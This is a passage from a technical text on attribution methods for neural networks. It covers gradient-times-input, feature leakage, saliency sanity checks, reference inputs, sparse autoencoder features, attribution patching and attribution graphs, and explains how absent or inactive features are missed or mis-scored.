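Adding the pertinent negatives changed the class in 100 percent of cases, but this is weak evidence of the explanations' quality because the search accepts only additions that change the class. Expert reactions are better evidence. Dhurandhar and colleagues also trained a network to rate invoices as low, medium or high risk from a list of warning signs and reassuring facts, and asked specialists about 45 of its decisions. The specialists accepted 94.7 percent of the pertinent negatives and 90.3 percent of the pertinent positives. For one medium-risk invoice, the pertinent negative was that the vendor did not appear on any list of forbidden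 parties, and an expert confirmed that such a listing would have blocked the invoice.

A pertinent negative is a feature whose absence supports the decision, whereas a present feature with negative relevance counts against it. The search takes far more computation than a gradient, because it runs 1,000 steps for each of nine values of c. It also compares the input only with the class that is easiest to reach. The medium-risk invoice could have moved towards low or high risk, but the explanation covers only the move to high.

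### Explaining an absence with a different input

Gradient-times-input can reveal the role of an absent feature if the analyst applies it to another input that has the feature. On the calculator display, the score for "two" is −f. When the analyst applies the method to this score for a picture of an 8, the upper-left and lower-right segments each get a relevance of −50 percent. Lighting these segments counts against a 2, so recognizing a 2 depends on their being dark.

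Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, call this non-target attribution and show that absences also matter in networks trained on ordinary photographs. For each unit near the end of a network, they took the 100 images that activated it most and covered a corner of each with a patch that suppresses the unit. In VGG19, the average activation fell from 2.98 to 0.94, while random patches lowered it only to 2.68. Some units that respond to one dog breed also seem to depend on the absence of features of similar breeds.

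Overlooking absent features can leave a bias in place. Hesse and colleagues trained networks on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a colourful patch beside it. The usual remedy is to penalise the network during training if the patch has relevance for the output "benign". With this penalty, the network still recognised only 17 percent of malignant lesions with a patch, because it had learned to treat a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. A second penalty, on the patch's relevance for "malignant" in benign images, raised this to 43 percent. Accuracy on images without patches rose from 77 to 81 percent, matching a network trained on unbiased data. The second penalty roughly doubled the computation.

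### Feature leakage

The raw gradient can assign relevance to absent features, but it can also mark parts of an image that are irrelevant to the decision. To test this, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli built a data set called BlockMNIST for *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*. Each image consists of two blocks of 28 × 28 pixels, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains the same square pattern of lines in every image and carries no information about the class.

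The networks Shah and colleagues trained were 99.99 percent accurate. Erasing the square pattern left almost every prediction unchanged, so the networks relied on the digit. Yet their gradients highlighted both blocks. Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradient also marks places where the digit appears in other images, an effect they call feature leakage. To check this, they trained networks on images with the digit always on top, and the gradients of those networks highlighted only the digit.

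The gradients also improved after adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered slightly to make it fail. On the original data set, with the digit in either position, the gradients of adversarially trained networks highlighted the digit and little of the square pattern. It is still unclear why this training helps.

A simplified version of the data shows the leakage more exactly. Each input has ten entries. One of the first five is +1 or −1, depending on the class, and the other nine are zero. A standard network with 10,000 hidden units classified every test input correctly, but its gradient was equally large for all of the first five entries. Shah and colleagues proved that an infinitely wide network can have this property while separating the classes by the widest possible margin. The gradient of an adversarially trained network was largest for the one nonzero entry.

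These inputs are sparse, and the standard network's gradient has the same fault as a linear malware detector's. Multiplying by the input would remove the four absent entries and leave the correct one. Multiplying helps less on the full images, because the square pattern consists of inked pixels. Integrated gradients and LRP also highlighted the pattern in standard networks.

For blank pixels, leakage is often a reasonable estimate of how drawing there would change the score. Drawing part of a 0 or 1 in the uninformative block, for example, could well change it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the gradients reflect such hypothetical changes, but warn that an analyst would naturally read the highlighted block as important to the current decision. Relevance on the inked lines of the pattern is harder to defend, since erasing them hardly ever changes the decision.

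The researchers also tested gradients on photographs, where nobody knows which pixels should matter. They kept only the pixels with the largest derivatives in each image, blacked out the rest and trained a new network on the results. They then did the same with the smallest derivatives. On two photograph collections, when they kept less than about 40 percent of the pixels, the ones with the smallest derivatives gave better accuracy. With adversarially trained networks, the pixels with the largest derivatives gave better accuracy, as expected if large derivatives mark the pixels that matter. The new networks may use different features from the original ones, so BlockMNIST provides clearer evidence.

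### Products that resemble the input

A gradient-times-input image of a digit usually looks like the digit, which can make the explanation seem better than it is. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether explanations change when a network loses what it has learned. They replaced its trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new explanations with the original. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 percent of those labels.

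The raw gradient changed substantially in both tests. Gradient-times-input maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had random weights, and a handwritten 0 when the network was trained on shuffled labels. The input's shape persisted most strongly for digits on a background of zeros. Pixel rankings by absolute relevance also stayed similar when the weights were randomised. But when Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

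The zeros alone can produce this result. Suppose that a share p of the pixels is white, with the value 1, and the rest are black, with the value 0. Multiply the image by two unrelated random gradients and rank the pixels by absolute value each time. All black pixels tie for last place in both rankings, while the white ones appear above them in random order. In a large image, the rank correlation is then about

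3(1 − p) / (3(1 − p) + p²).

If a fifth of the pixels are white, the expected rank correlation between the absolute relevances is 0.98, even though the two gradients are unrelated. For an average Drebin app, it is practically 1. If the relevances keep their signs, the expected correlation is zero, because a white pixel is equally likely to be above or below the black ones in either ranking.

On sparse inputs, a high correlation between the absolute values of two explanations therefore shows only that both cover the features present in the input. A fairer test would compare how the explanations rank these features alone. Adebayo and colleagues' results do show that a recognisable digit in an explanation is not evidence that the classifier has learned anything.

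*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirms that multiplying by the input is responsible. Without this step, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT were sensitive to random weights, and integrated gradients for a network trained on random labels showed almost no trace of the digit. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) proposes a modified version of gradient-times-input. For a digit classifier fitted to randomised data, the original method still showed a clear 3, which the modified version removed.

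### Adding a constant to every pixel

Some programs store digits with 0 for black and 1 for white, and others use −1 and 0. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, showed that this choice can change an explanation without affecting any decision, much as a shift of word embeddings can. Each unit in a network's first layer computes w·x + b. If m is the constant added to the input, changing the bias to b − w·m cancels it exactly:

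w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b.

The two networks have the same weights, outputs and gradients. For the digit classifier, m was −1 for every pixel, and both versions were 98.3 percent accurate.

Shifting the input by m changes gradient-times-input from x ⊙ ∇f to (x + m) ⊙ ∇f. Suppose a white pixel and a black pixel both have a derivative of 0.5. In the first encoding, white is 1 and black is 0, so their products are 0.5 and 0. In the second, white is 0 and black is −1, so the products are 0 and −0.5. The explanation now assigns relevance to the background and none to the digit.

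The table shows how this affects an entire explanation for the calculator display. It gives the relevances of the upper-left and lower-right segments under three encodings. The third encoding uses −1 and 1, the standardised values of these segments when half of the data are twos and half are eights.

| Value of a dark / lit segment | Input at which all values are zero | Explanation of a 2 | Explanation of an 8 |
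|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 1 | blank display | undefined | +50%, +50% |
| −1 / 0 | all segments lit | −50%, −50% | undefined |
| −1 / 1 | all segments half lit | −50%, −50% | +50%, +50% |

The classifier makes the same decisions in all three rows. With the second encoding, gradient-times-input compares the display with an 8, so it can explain a 2 by its missing segments but assigns zero relevance to every segment of an 8.

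Kindermans and colleagues also showed that someone who controls the encoding can choose the explanation. To make the explanation of a digit x look like a picture s, they shifted x by m = s/∇f − x, dividing entry by entry, so that (x + m) ⊙ ∇f = s. They limited the shift to 0.3 per pixel to keep the digit visible, and the explanation still showed a drawing of a cat.

Rescaling a feature and adjusting the classifier to compensate changes the raw gradient but not gradient-times-input, whereas shifting the feature does the reverse. For example, multiplying a feature by 10 makes its derivative ten times smaller, which can lower its rank by raw gradient, but the product of the derivative and the input stays the same.

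### Standardised counts

Many programs standardise features before training by subtracting the mean μ of each feature and dividing by its standard deviation σ. The division does no harm to gradient-times-input, but the subtraction is a shift. The standardised value is z = (x − μ)/σ, and the derivative with respect to z is σ times the derivative with respect to x. Their product is

z · ∂f/∂z = (x − μ) · ∂f/∂x.

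An absent feature, with x = 0, now gets −μ·∂f/∂x instead of zero.

Baehrens and colleagues standardised the substructure counts of their molecules in this way. Suppose a substructure has a mean count of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and each copy raises the score by 2. A molecule without it has a standardised value of −0.33 and gets a product of −0.2, while a molecule with one copy gets 1.8. The negative product makes sense as a comparison with the average molecule, because lacking the substructure makes a molecule slightly safer. But a substructure that is present can also get a product of zero. This happens to a molecule with one copy when the mean count is exactly one, even if removing that copy would change the decision.

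If a linear malware detector used standardised 0/1 features, absent strings would account for half of the total relevance before normalization. A string with weight w that occurs in a share p of the apps has relevance (1 − p)w in apps that contain it and −pw in the others. Averaged over all apps, its presence and its absence each contribute p(1 − p)|w| in absolute value.

Most strings are rare, so each absent string would get very little relevance, and half a million small entries would mainly enlarge the l1 norm. The relevance of common strings would change more. LAUNCHER would get only 4 percent of its weight in apps that contain it, as in a deletion test that fills in averages, but −96 percent in the few apps that lack it. Dividing by the standard deviation without subtracting the mean puts features on a common scale and keeps absent ones at zero.

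### Choosing the reference input

All of these variants follow from one formula, (x − x₀) ⊙ ∇f(x), where x₀ is the reference input. Gradient-times-input uses x₀ = 0 in whatever encoding the classifier receives. If the analyst chooses x₀ in the original data and preprocesses it the same way as x, shifts and changes of unit no longer affect the result. In the cat experiment, integrated gradients failed with both a black reference and a reference of zeros, but neither reference had the cat pattern added. If the researchers had shifted the reference along with the digit, the explanation would have stayed the same.

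The analyst then has to choose a reference. A black image is a common choice for digits, but it again gives zero relevance to the blank pixels where strokes are missing. Hesse and colleagues point out that black pixels in natural photographs can be part of an object, so black does not reliably mean that nothing is there. For colour images, Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest the median or most common pixel value. An 8 would be a good reference for explaining why a digit is a 2 and not an 8, but a poor one for explaining why it is not a 7.

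Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, examined this choice using the Lorenz-63 model, a simplified description of fluid flow whose equations are known. Its three variables, x, y and z, trace a path with two connected lobes. The researchers trained a network to forecast the variables a short time ahead, which it did almost perfectly, and compared explanations of its forecasts with derivatives calculated from the equations.

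In the original coordinates, gradient-times-input explains each forecast by comparison with a reference of zeros, a state the system never enters once it has settled on its usual path. Standardising the variables makes the mean state the reference, but the system may never be in that state either. The path that integrated gradients follows can also pass through impossible states, as it does with DNA.

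Between the lobes, small changes in x or y determine which lobe the system enters next, and the raw gradient is largest. But x and y are close to zero there, so gradient-times-input gives them little relevance. A forecaster who wants to know which measurement errors matter most would need the raw gradient.

Higgs and colleagues found almost no correlation between the signed values of the raw gradient and gradient-times-input for the same network. They also calculated three physical references from the equations: the derivative, the derivative multiplied by the state, and the derivative averaged along a path from a chosen starting state. Except for one variant of LRP, the methods agreed well with the reference that matched their formula, with correlations between absolute values of 0.86 to 0.99. With a mismatched reference, the correlations were only 0.19 to 0.33. A low correlation may therefore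 mean only that the method and the reference measure different things.

Sensible references can also give different explanations of the same prediction. Higgs and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Mamalakis and colleagues, in which a network estimated the global mean temperature from a map of yearly temperatures. With a reference of 0°C everywhere, the explanation for a prediction of 15.4°C highlighted the tropics and subtropics. With the average map for 1850 to 1880 as the reference, the explanation for 2022 highlighted land and midlatitude oceans, which had warmed since then. With a map for 2025 as the reference, the contributions were small because the two predictions differed by only 0.3°C.

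## Sparse internal features of neural networks: gradient times activation

To explain how a network reaches its output, researchers use features inside it as well as inputs such as permissions, words, letters and pixels. They often find these internal features with a sparse autoencoder. Nearly all of the autoencoder's features are zero for any given input, so the raw gradient again ranks many absent features. Multiplying the gradient by each feature's value removes them, but some of the removed features explain the output.

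### From a dense state to a few active features

At each layer, a network represents every token or image patch by a list of numbers, the activation vector h. It has hardly any zeros, and a single entry often responds to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large set of directions w₁, …, w_m and rewrites h as

h = z₁w₁ + … + z_m w_m + b + e,

where b is a constant vector and e is the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. Each direction is a feature, and its coefficient zₖ is the feature's activation. A feature is active if its activation is non-zero. Many features correspond to something people can name, such as white tail feathers in photographs of birds.

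Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, describes how a sparse autoencoder (SAE) keeps most activations at zero. The SAE computes an encoder score for every feature, then applies a selection rule. A TopK rule keeps the k largest positive scores, a ReLU rule keeps all positive scores, and a JumpReLU rule keeps scores above a separate threshold for each feature. Public SAEs for the small language model Pythia-70M keep 16 of 32,768 features per token.

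A zero is more meaningful here than in a word embedding because the sum then contains none of that feature's direction. However, setting every activation to zero leaves b + e, a state the network may never reach.

### The derivative for a feature

Let g be the gradient of the score f with respect to h. Raising zₖ moves h along wₖ, so by the chain rule the derivative of f with respect to zₖ is the dot product g·wₖ. An analyst computes g once and then needs only one dot product per feature, whether the feature is active or not. Gradient times activation is

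zₖ(g·wₖ),

which estimates how far the score would fall if zₖ became zero while the rest of h, including e, stayed the same.

The error e can have relevance too. Taking the dot product of g with both sides of the formula for h gives one product per feature plus the terms g·b and g·e. For two of the Pythia-70M SAEs, Li reports that e accounts for 12.5 and 14.8 percent of the variance. Dividing the feature products by their own l1 norm hides how much of the score depends on e, so it is better to give the error its own entry.

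### Ranking features in photographs of birds

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) compared feature rankings with and without the activation in *From Activation to Intervention*. They used DINOv3, a vision model that divides a photograph into 256 patches and also computes a summary vector for the whole image. One SAE described the patches with 16,384 features, about 32 of them active per patch, and a second SAE described the summary vector. They took the activation of one summary feature as the score and explained it by the patch features.

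They first selected the patches that held at least 80 percent of the gradient's total norm. They then ranked each patch feature by the sum of |zₖ(g·wₖ)| over these patches. The absolute values prevent positive and negative contributions in different patches from cancelling. For one summary feature, the top of the ranking was:

| Patch feature | Rank by product | Average activation | Average absolute derivative | Rank by derivative |
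|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14716 | 1 | 339.67 | 0.016 | 3 |
| 10967 | 2 | 238.85 | 0.004 | 146 |
| 9392 | 3 | 59.24 | 0.008 | 20 |
| 7323 | 4 | 33.04 | 0.006 | 51 |
| 4630 | 5 | 77.92 | 0.005 | 71 |

Feature 10967 ranks second because it is strongly active, although 145 features have larger derivatives. When Gu and colleagues selected the 128 features with the largest derivatives, 96.0 percent were inactive in every selected patch.

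Feature 7323 ranks above feature 4630 even though the product of its average activation and average derivative is smaller. Feature 7323 is probably most active in the patches where its derivative is large, so multiplying the averages would underestimate its relevance.

A very large activation can also push a rather unspecific feature to the top of the ranking. Feature 14716 ranked first for all three summary features that Gu and colleagues show in detail. It is most active on the background, and altering it changes nearly the whole image. Like LAUNCHER in the malware detectors, it contributes to the score but hardly distinguishes one image from another.

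To test the ranking, the researchers changed selected features, turned the result back into an image and ran DINOv3 on that image. Changing top-ranked features moved the target by 7.70 on average, compared with 0.23 for random active features and 0.01 for the lowest-ranked ones. Part of this difference is because the top features were changed more. Relative to the size of the change, the effect was 1.94 percent for top-ranked features and 0.20 percent for random active ones.

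Ranking features by derivative alone worked slightly better when the researchers changed only a few of them. When they changed more, ranking by the product of derivative and activation gave better control, moving the target more and other summary features less. The product only determined which features to change, while the derivative set the size and direction of each change, as expected when the aim is to raise or lower a score rather than explain it.

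### Comparing two runs

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, treat activation patching as the standard test of what a component does. A researcher runs a network on two similar inputs, replaces one component's activation in the first run with its value from the second, and measures how the output changes. This takes one run per component, which is slow for thousands of features. Attribution patching estimates all these changes from a single gradient. If a feature's activation is z in the first run and z′ in the second, the estimated change in the score is

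(z′ − z)·∂f/∂z.

Setting z′ = 0 gives −z·∂f/∂z, so the estimated fall in the score is gradient times activation. The second run therefore serves as the reference input, and gradient times activation is the special case where all the reference's features are inactive.

A feature that is inactive in one run can still receive relevance when that run is compared with a real second run. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an unknown "Michael Batkin" and found "can't answer" features that well-known names suppress. The table uses made-up numbers for a model that answers a question about Jordan but not about Batkin. The score measures how strongly the model favours answering.

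| Feature | Activation, Jordan | Activation, Batkin | Derivative, Jordan | Gradient times activation | Estimated fall with Batkin's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known name | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Can't answer | 0 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Question about sport | 4 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

Gradient times activation gives the "can't answer" feature zero relevance, while attribution patching gives it the most. However, attribution patching gives the sport feature zero because it is equally active in both runs, even though it raises the score. Comparing the two runs explains only why the model treats Jordan differently from Batkin, and a different second prompt could produce a different explanation. Both methods give zero to a feature that is inactive in both runs.

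### How well the product predicts an ablation

Ablating a feature means setting it to zero. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared the predicted and actual effects of ablation in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. Their eleven tasks included naming capitals, finding antonyms and doing arithmetic. They ablated a feature at every token after the first, so the predicted change was minus the sum of its gradient-times-activation products over those tokens.

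Among ablations that had any effect, the prediction had the right sign in 91 to 97 percent of cases, depending on the model. Predictions from regressing the output on the feature's activation had the right sign in only 17 to 35 percent. The regression was at a disadvantage because it used only the activation at the last token, where many features are inactive, and a prediction of zero counted as wrong.

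A feature's correlation can therefore be a poor predictor of what the feature does. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", ablating the feature that a correlation-based method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it from 34.9 to 40.3 percent. A single gradient predicted both results closely. Guo and colleagues chose this example afterwards to illustrate the difference, so it does not show how often such cases occur.

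They also steered the models by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to h. For small steps, the median ratio of the actual to the predicted effect was between 1.000 and 1.001 in every model. When the step was as large as the feature's highest observed activation, the prediction still had the right sign for nearly all features. At five times that size, the error was more than half the size of the prediction for most features. The linear estimate failed mainly at values the feature never normally takes, and an ablation doesn't reach those values because it only moves the feature between its current value and zero.

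An analyst who averages over many prompts should multiply activation by derivative for each prompt before averaging, because the average product can differ from the product of the averages. Suppose a feature is active in one prompt out of ten, with an activation of 10 and a derivative of 1, and its derivative is zero in the other nine. The average product is 1, but the average activation times the average derivative is 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. The difference of 0.9 is the covariance between activation and derivative. Guo and colleagues found that this covariance was larger than the product of the averages for a substantial share of features.

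They also proved that activations and outputs alone cannot, in general, determine the effect of an ablation. As with DNA, two networks can agree on every observed state but have different slopes in a direction in which those states never vary. Subtracting that part of the gradient made sense for DNA, but an ablation can move the network outside the observed states, so here the slope in that direction contributes to the ablation's effect.

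### Correcting the estimate with second derivatives

Let δ be the change in a component's activation and Δ the resulting change in the score. Zhang and Wang split Δ into the estimate from attribution patching, a second-order term and a remainder:

Δ = ∇f·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ),

where H is the Hessian. The size of the remainder Φ(δ) is at most L‖δ‖³/6, where L limits how fast the Hessian changes between the two activations. Their correction adds the second-order term to the estimate and leaves only the remainder as error.

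The second-order term corrects the gradient estimate for the toy malware detector with the score f(x) = x₁² + 3x₁x₂ − 0.5. For the change δ = (−1, 1), which swaps one permission for the other, the gradient estimate was +1, but the score actually changes by −1. The second derivatives are ∂²f/∂x₁² = 2, ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ = 3 and ∂²f/∂x₂² = 0, so the second-order term is ½(2 − 6) = −2. Adding it gives −1, which is exact because the second-order expansion of a quadratic function has no remainder.

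The correction needs only the vector Hδ, not the full Hessian, which would take too much memory to store. Hδ is the gradient of the single number ∇f·δ, so one additional backward pass is enough to compute it.

Zhang and Wang tested the correction mainly on attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. The table gives the mean error for the five components with the largest actual effects, as a percentage of the range of actual effects. In the "names" task, the model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". In the "numbers" task it has to give a larger number, and in the "facts" task it has to give a fact.

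| Model and task | Attribution patching | Correction in one step | Correction in five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-2, numbers | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |

On Pythia-410M, the one-step correction more than doubled the error, because the change in activation was so large that the curve fitted at its start no longer described the network at its end. Dividing the change into K smaller steps, with a new gradient and correction at each, reduces the bound on the remainder by a factor of K². Five steps take about as many backward passes as integrated gradients with ten, and the two methods were usually about equally accurate. For Llama, Zhang and Wang estimated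 that integrated gradients would take 25 days per task on one processor. Neither method helped much with the Gemma model's recall of facts.

Most of the error comes from the layers after the component. Zhang and Wang tried a correction that used only the curvature of the component's own activation function, and it made the estimates far worse, with errors above 750 percent.

They also propose a reliability score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the original estimate. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89 percent of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. But it flagged 40 percent of all components, and about two thirds of the flags were false alarms. Computing the score already requires the second-order term, so correcting every component in one step would take no extra computation. The score is therefore most useful for choosing which components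 need several steps.

In practice, the correction helped less for SAE features. Zhang and Wang examined about 2,500 features in each of two GPT-2 layers, and the correction reduced the average error by 81.5 and 85.5 percent, respectively. But the uncorrected estimates already had correlations of at least 0.9996 with the actual effects, which left little to improve. A linear estimate probably works so well for a single feature because the feature is usually a small part of h.

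### Finding a set of components that is enough

Knowing each feature's effect accurately does not show which set of features is enough to produce an output, because features can be redundant or work only in combination. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train a ranking to find such sets. Each component is ranked by an adjustable number. At every training step, they choose a random k, keep the k highest-ranked components mostly at their values from the first run, and move the others towards their values from the second. They adjust the numbers so that the model keeps its original output.

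Arora and colleagues prove that the first adjustment is essentially attribution patching with the gradient taken at a blend of the two runs. On average, this adjustment equals a weighted form of integrated gradients. Further training improves on the first adjustment by accounting for interactions between components.

On a public benchmark, the trained ranking scored 5.6 and the next best entry scored 1.95. The benchmark measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains when only the top-ranked components keep their original values. Arora and colleagues point out that this measure has no upper limit and depends mostly on large sets of components. The winning entry also ranked connections between parts of the model. Arora and colleagues tested SAE features separately, in Llama 3.1 8B.

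### Attribution graphs

A feature near the output may explain a decision well without showing why that feature was active. To trace the cause, Ameisen and colleagues build an attribution graph, which connects the active features of one prompt from the input to the output. Their features come from a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts a network block's output from its input instead of re-expressing a single state. For the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, they trained up to 30 million features, of which roughly a hundred are active per token.

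The edge from an earlier feature s to a later feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t),

where a_s is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the derivative of t's input with respect to it. Each edge is therefore gradient times activation, with the input of t as the score. To make this exact, the researchers hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values for the prompt. The input of t is then a linear function of the earlier activations, and its incoming edges add up to it, provided that the graph also includes the tokens and the transcoder's errors.

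A graph can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the less important ones. They take the absolute values of a feature's incoming edges and divide them by their sum. This gives the same shares as a relevance vector without its signs. Their code also sets a small minimum for the sum, which prevents division by zero. To measure indirect influence, they multiply the shares along each path to the output and add up the paths. If feature B holds 50 percent of the output's shares and feature A holds 60 percent of B's, then A has an influence of 30 percent through B. With the matrix A of all shares, the total over paths of every length is

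A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

Keeping the features that account for about 80 percent of the influence makes the graph roughly ten times smaller. Because the influence shares ignore signs, two paths that cancel each other can both look important.

The researchers checked the graphs for 20 prompts by ablating every feature and measuring how later features changed. The rank correlation between influence and measured effect was 0.72. The graphs predicted effects reasonably well for the next few layers but much less well further on, because they describe a simplified copy of the network with fixed attention.

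### When an ablation changes which features are active

Li studied a further source of error. An ablation can push some inactive features above the cutoff of the selection rule and others below it, while a standard attribution graph assumes that the same features stay active. Suppose a TopK rule keeps two features, and the three highest encoder scores are 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. An ablation in the previous layer lowers the second score by 0.2:

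| Feature | Activation before | Predicted by the graph | Activation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Second | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 2.9 |

A change of 0.2 replaces one active feature with another, and the graph misses almost all of the effect. Such replacements are common. In five public pairs of TopK SAEs from neighbouring layers, zeroing one feature changed which features were selected in the next layer in 74 to 89 percent of cases. When it did, the features that entered or left the selection accounted for 73 to 84 percent of the squared change in activations.

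Li's margin graph also keeps the derivatives for inactive features. It adds the predicted change to every encoder score and reapplies the selection rule. For the SAEs at layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, this reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error of predicting no change. With a ReLU rule, under which activations rise smoothly from zero, the standard graph's error was 0.075, so the instability comes mostly from the jump at the cutoff.

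Predicting the active features better did not help to predict what the model would do. Li inserted both graphs' predictions into Pythia-70M and measured its preference for the verb form that agrees with the subject. Over 4,893 interventions, the average prediction error was 0.285 for the margin graph, 0.146 for the standard graph, and 0.237 for predicting no change. When one feature replaces another, the SAE's description of h changes more than h itself, and the error e changes in the opposite direction to compensate. The inserted predictions left out this change in e. Much of the apparent instability may therefore be in the SAE's description rather than in the network.

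The cutoff also affects comparisons between SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights. Li reconstructed one SAE's attribution graph from another's with a score of 0.85, where 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.47 when Li used only the second SAE's active features, and adding the 10 percent of its inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73 percent of the drop. Multiplying by the activation can therefore remove a feature that would have been active if training had started from different weights.

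Measuring the effects directly may be practical here, as with malware, because so few features are active. In Li's test on a graphics processor, recomputing 48 interventions exactly took 2.9 milliseconds, while predicting them with the margin graph took 10.3 milliseconds.

### Features that matter because they are inactive

Ameisen and colleagues include only active features in their graphs by default, and they list this as a limitation. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* likewise computes effects only for non-zero features. If a model answers a question because a known name suppressed its "can't answer" features, those features do not appear in the graph.

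The effect of the known name may be missing too. Let k be the activation of the "known name" feature, let the "can't answer" feature have the activation ReLU(1 − k), and let the score for answering be

f = 1 − ReLU(1 − k).

The same function illustrated saturation for DNA. It is flat at k = 2, so gradient times activation gives the known name no relevance, although removing it would lower the score from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients would again give the full contribution of 1.

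Ameisen and colleagues suggest three remedies. An analyst who already suspects a particular inactive feature can add it to the graph, but this gives up the advantage of exploring without a hypothesis. The analyst can also compare pairs of prompts, such as the Jordan and Batkin prompts, to find features that are active in only one of them. The third remedy is to ablate active features and look for inactive ones that are "one ablation away" from becoming active.

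Li's margin graph can be used to search for such features without running every ablation. In the public TopK SAEs, 80 to 90 percent of the features it predicted would become active did so, and its predictions included 82 to 92 percent of all the features that became active. But with a TopK rule, a feature can become active merely because another has dropped out, so an analyst would still need to test whether the newly active feature affects the output.

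Studying the network's weights over many prompts can also miss suppression. Many large weights between features never have any effect, and one way to filter them out is to keep only pairs of features that are sometimes active together. Ameisen and colleagues warn that this filter would discard the strongest suppressing connections, because a feature that always suppresses another is never active at the same time.

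Suppression is easier to find when the suppressing feature is active and its target is in the graph, because the edge between them is then negative. *DifFRACT* (2026) uses such edges in image-generation models. Switching an image from one concept to another required changing both the features of the current concept and the features that suppressed the alternative. Ranking features by their activation on the current concept would not have revealed the suppressing features.

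The effect of a word's absence is even harder to detect when it works through attention. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes a feature that responds to "com" at the end of web addresses. If "twitter" also appears in the text, it draws attention away from the token that activates the feature, and the activation falls. More copies of such a distracting word lower it further. The activation therefore depends partly on "twitter" being absent. A graph that holds attention patterns fixed cannot show this dependence, even if the analyst adds the inactive feature for "twitter", because the effect works entirely through attention.

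Most descriptions of features would not mention the missing word either, because researchers usually interpret a feature from the inputs that activate it most, and those inputs contain little of whatever suppresses it. Hesse and colleagues therefore recommend also looking for inputs that minimize the activation, which can reveal what has to be absent for the feature to activate.
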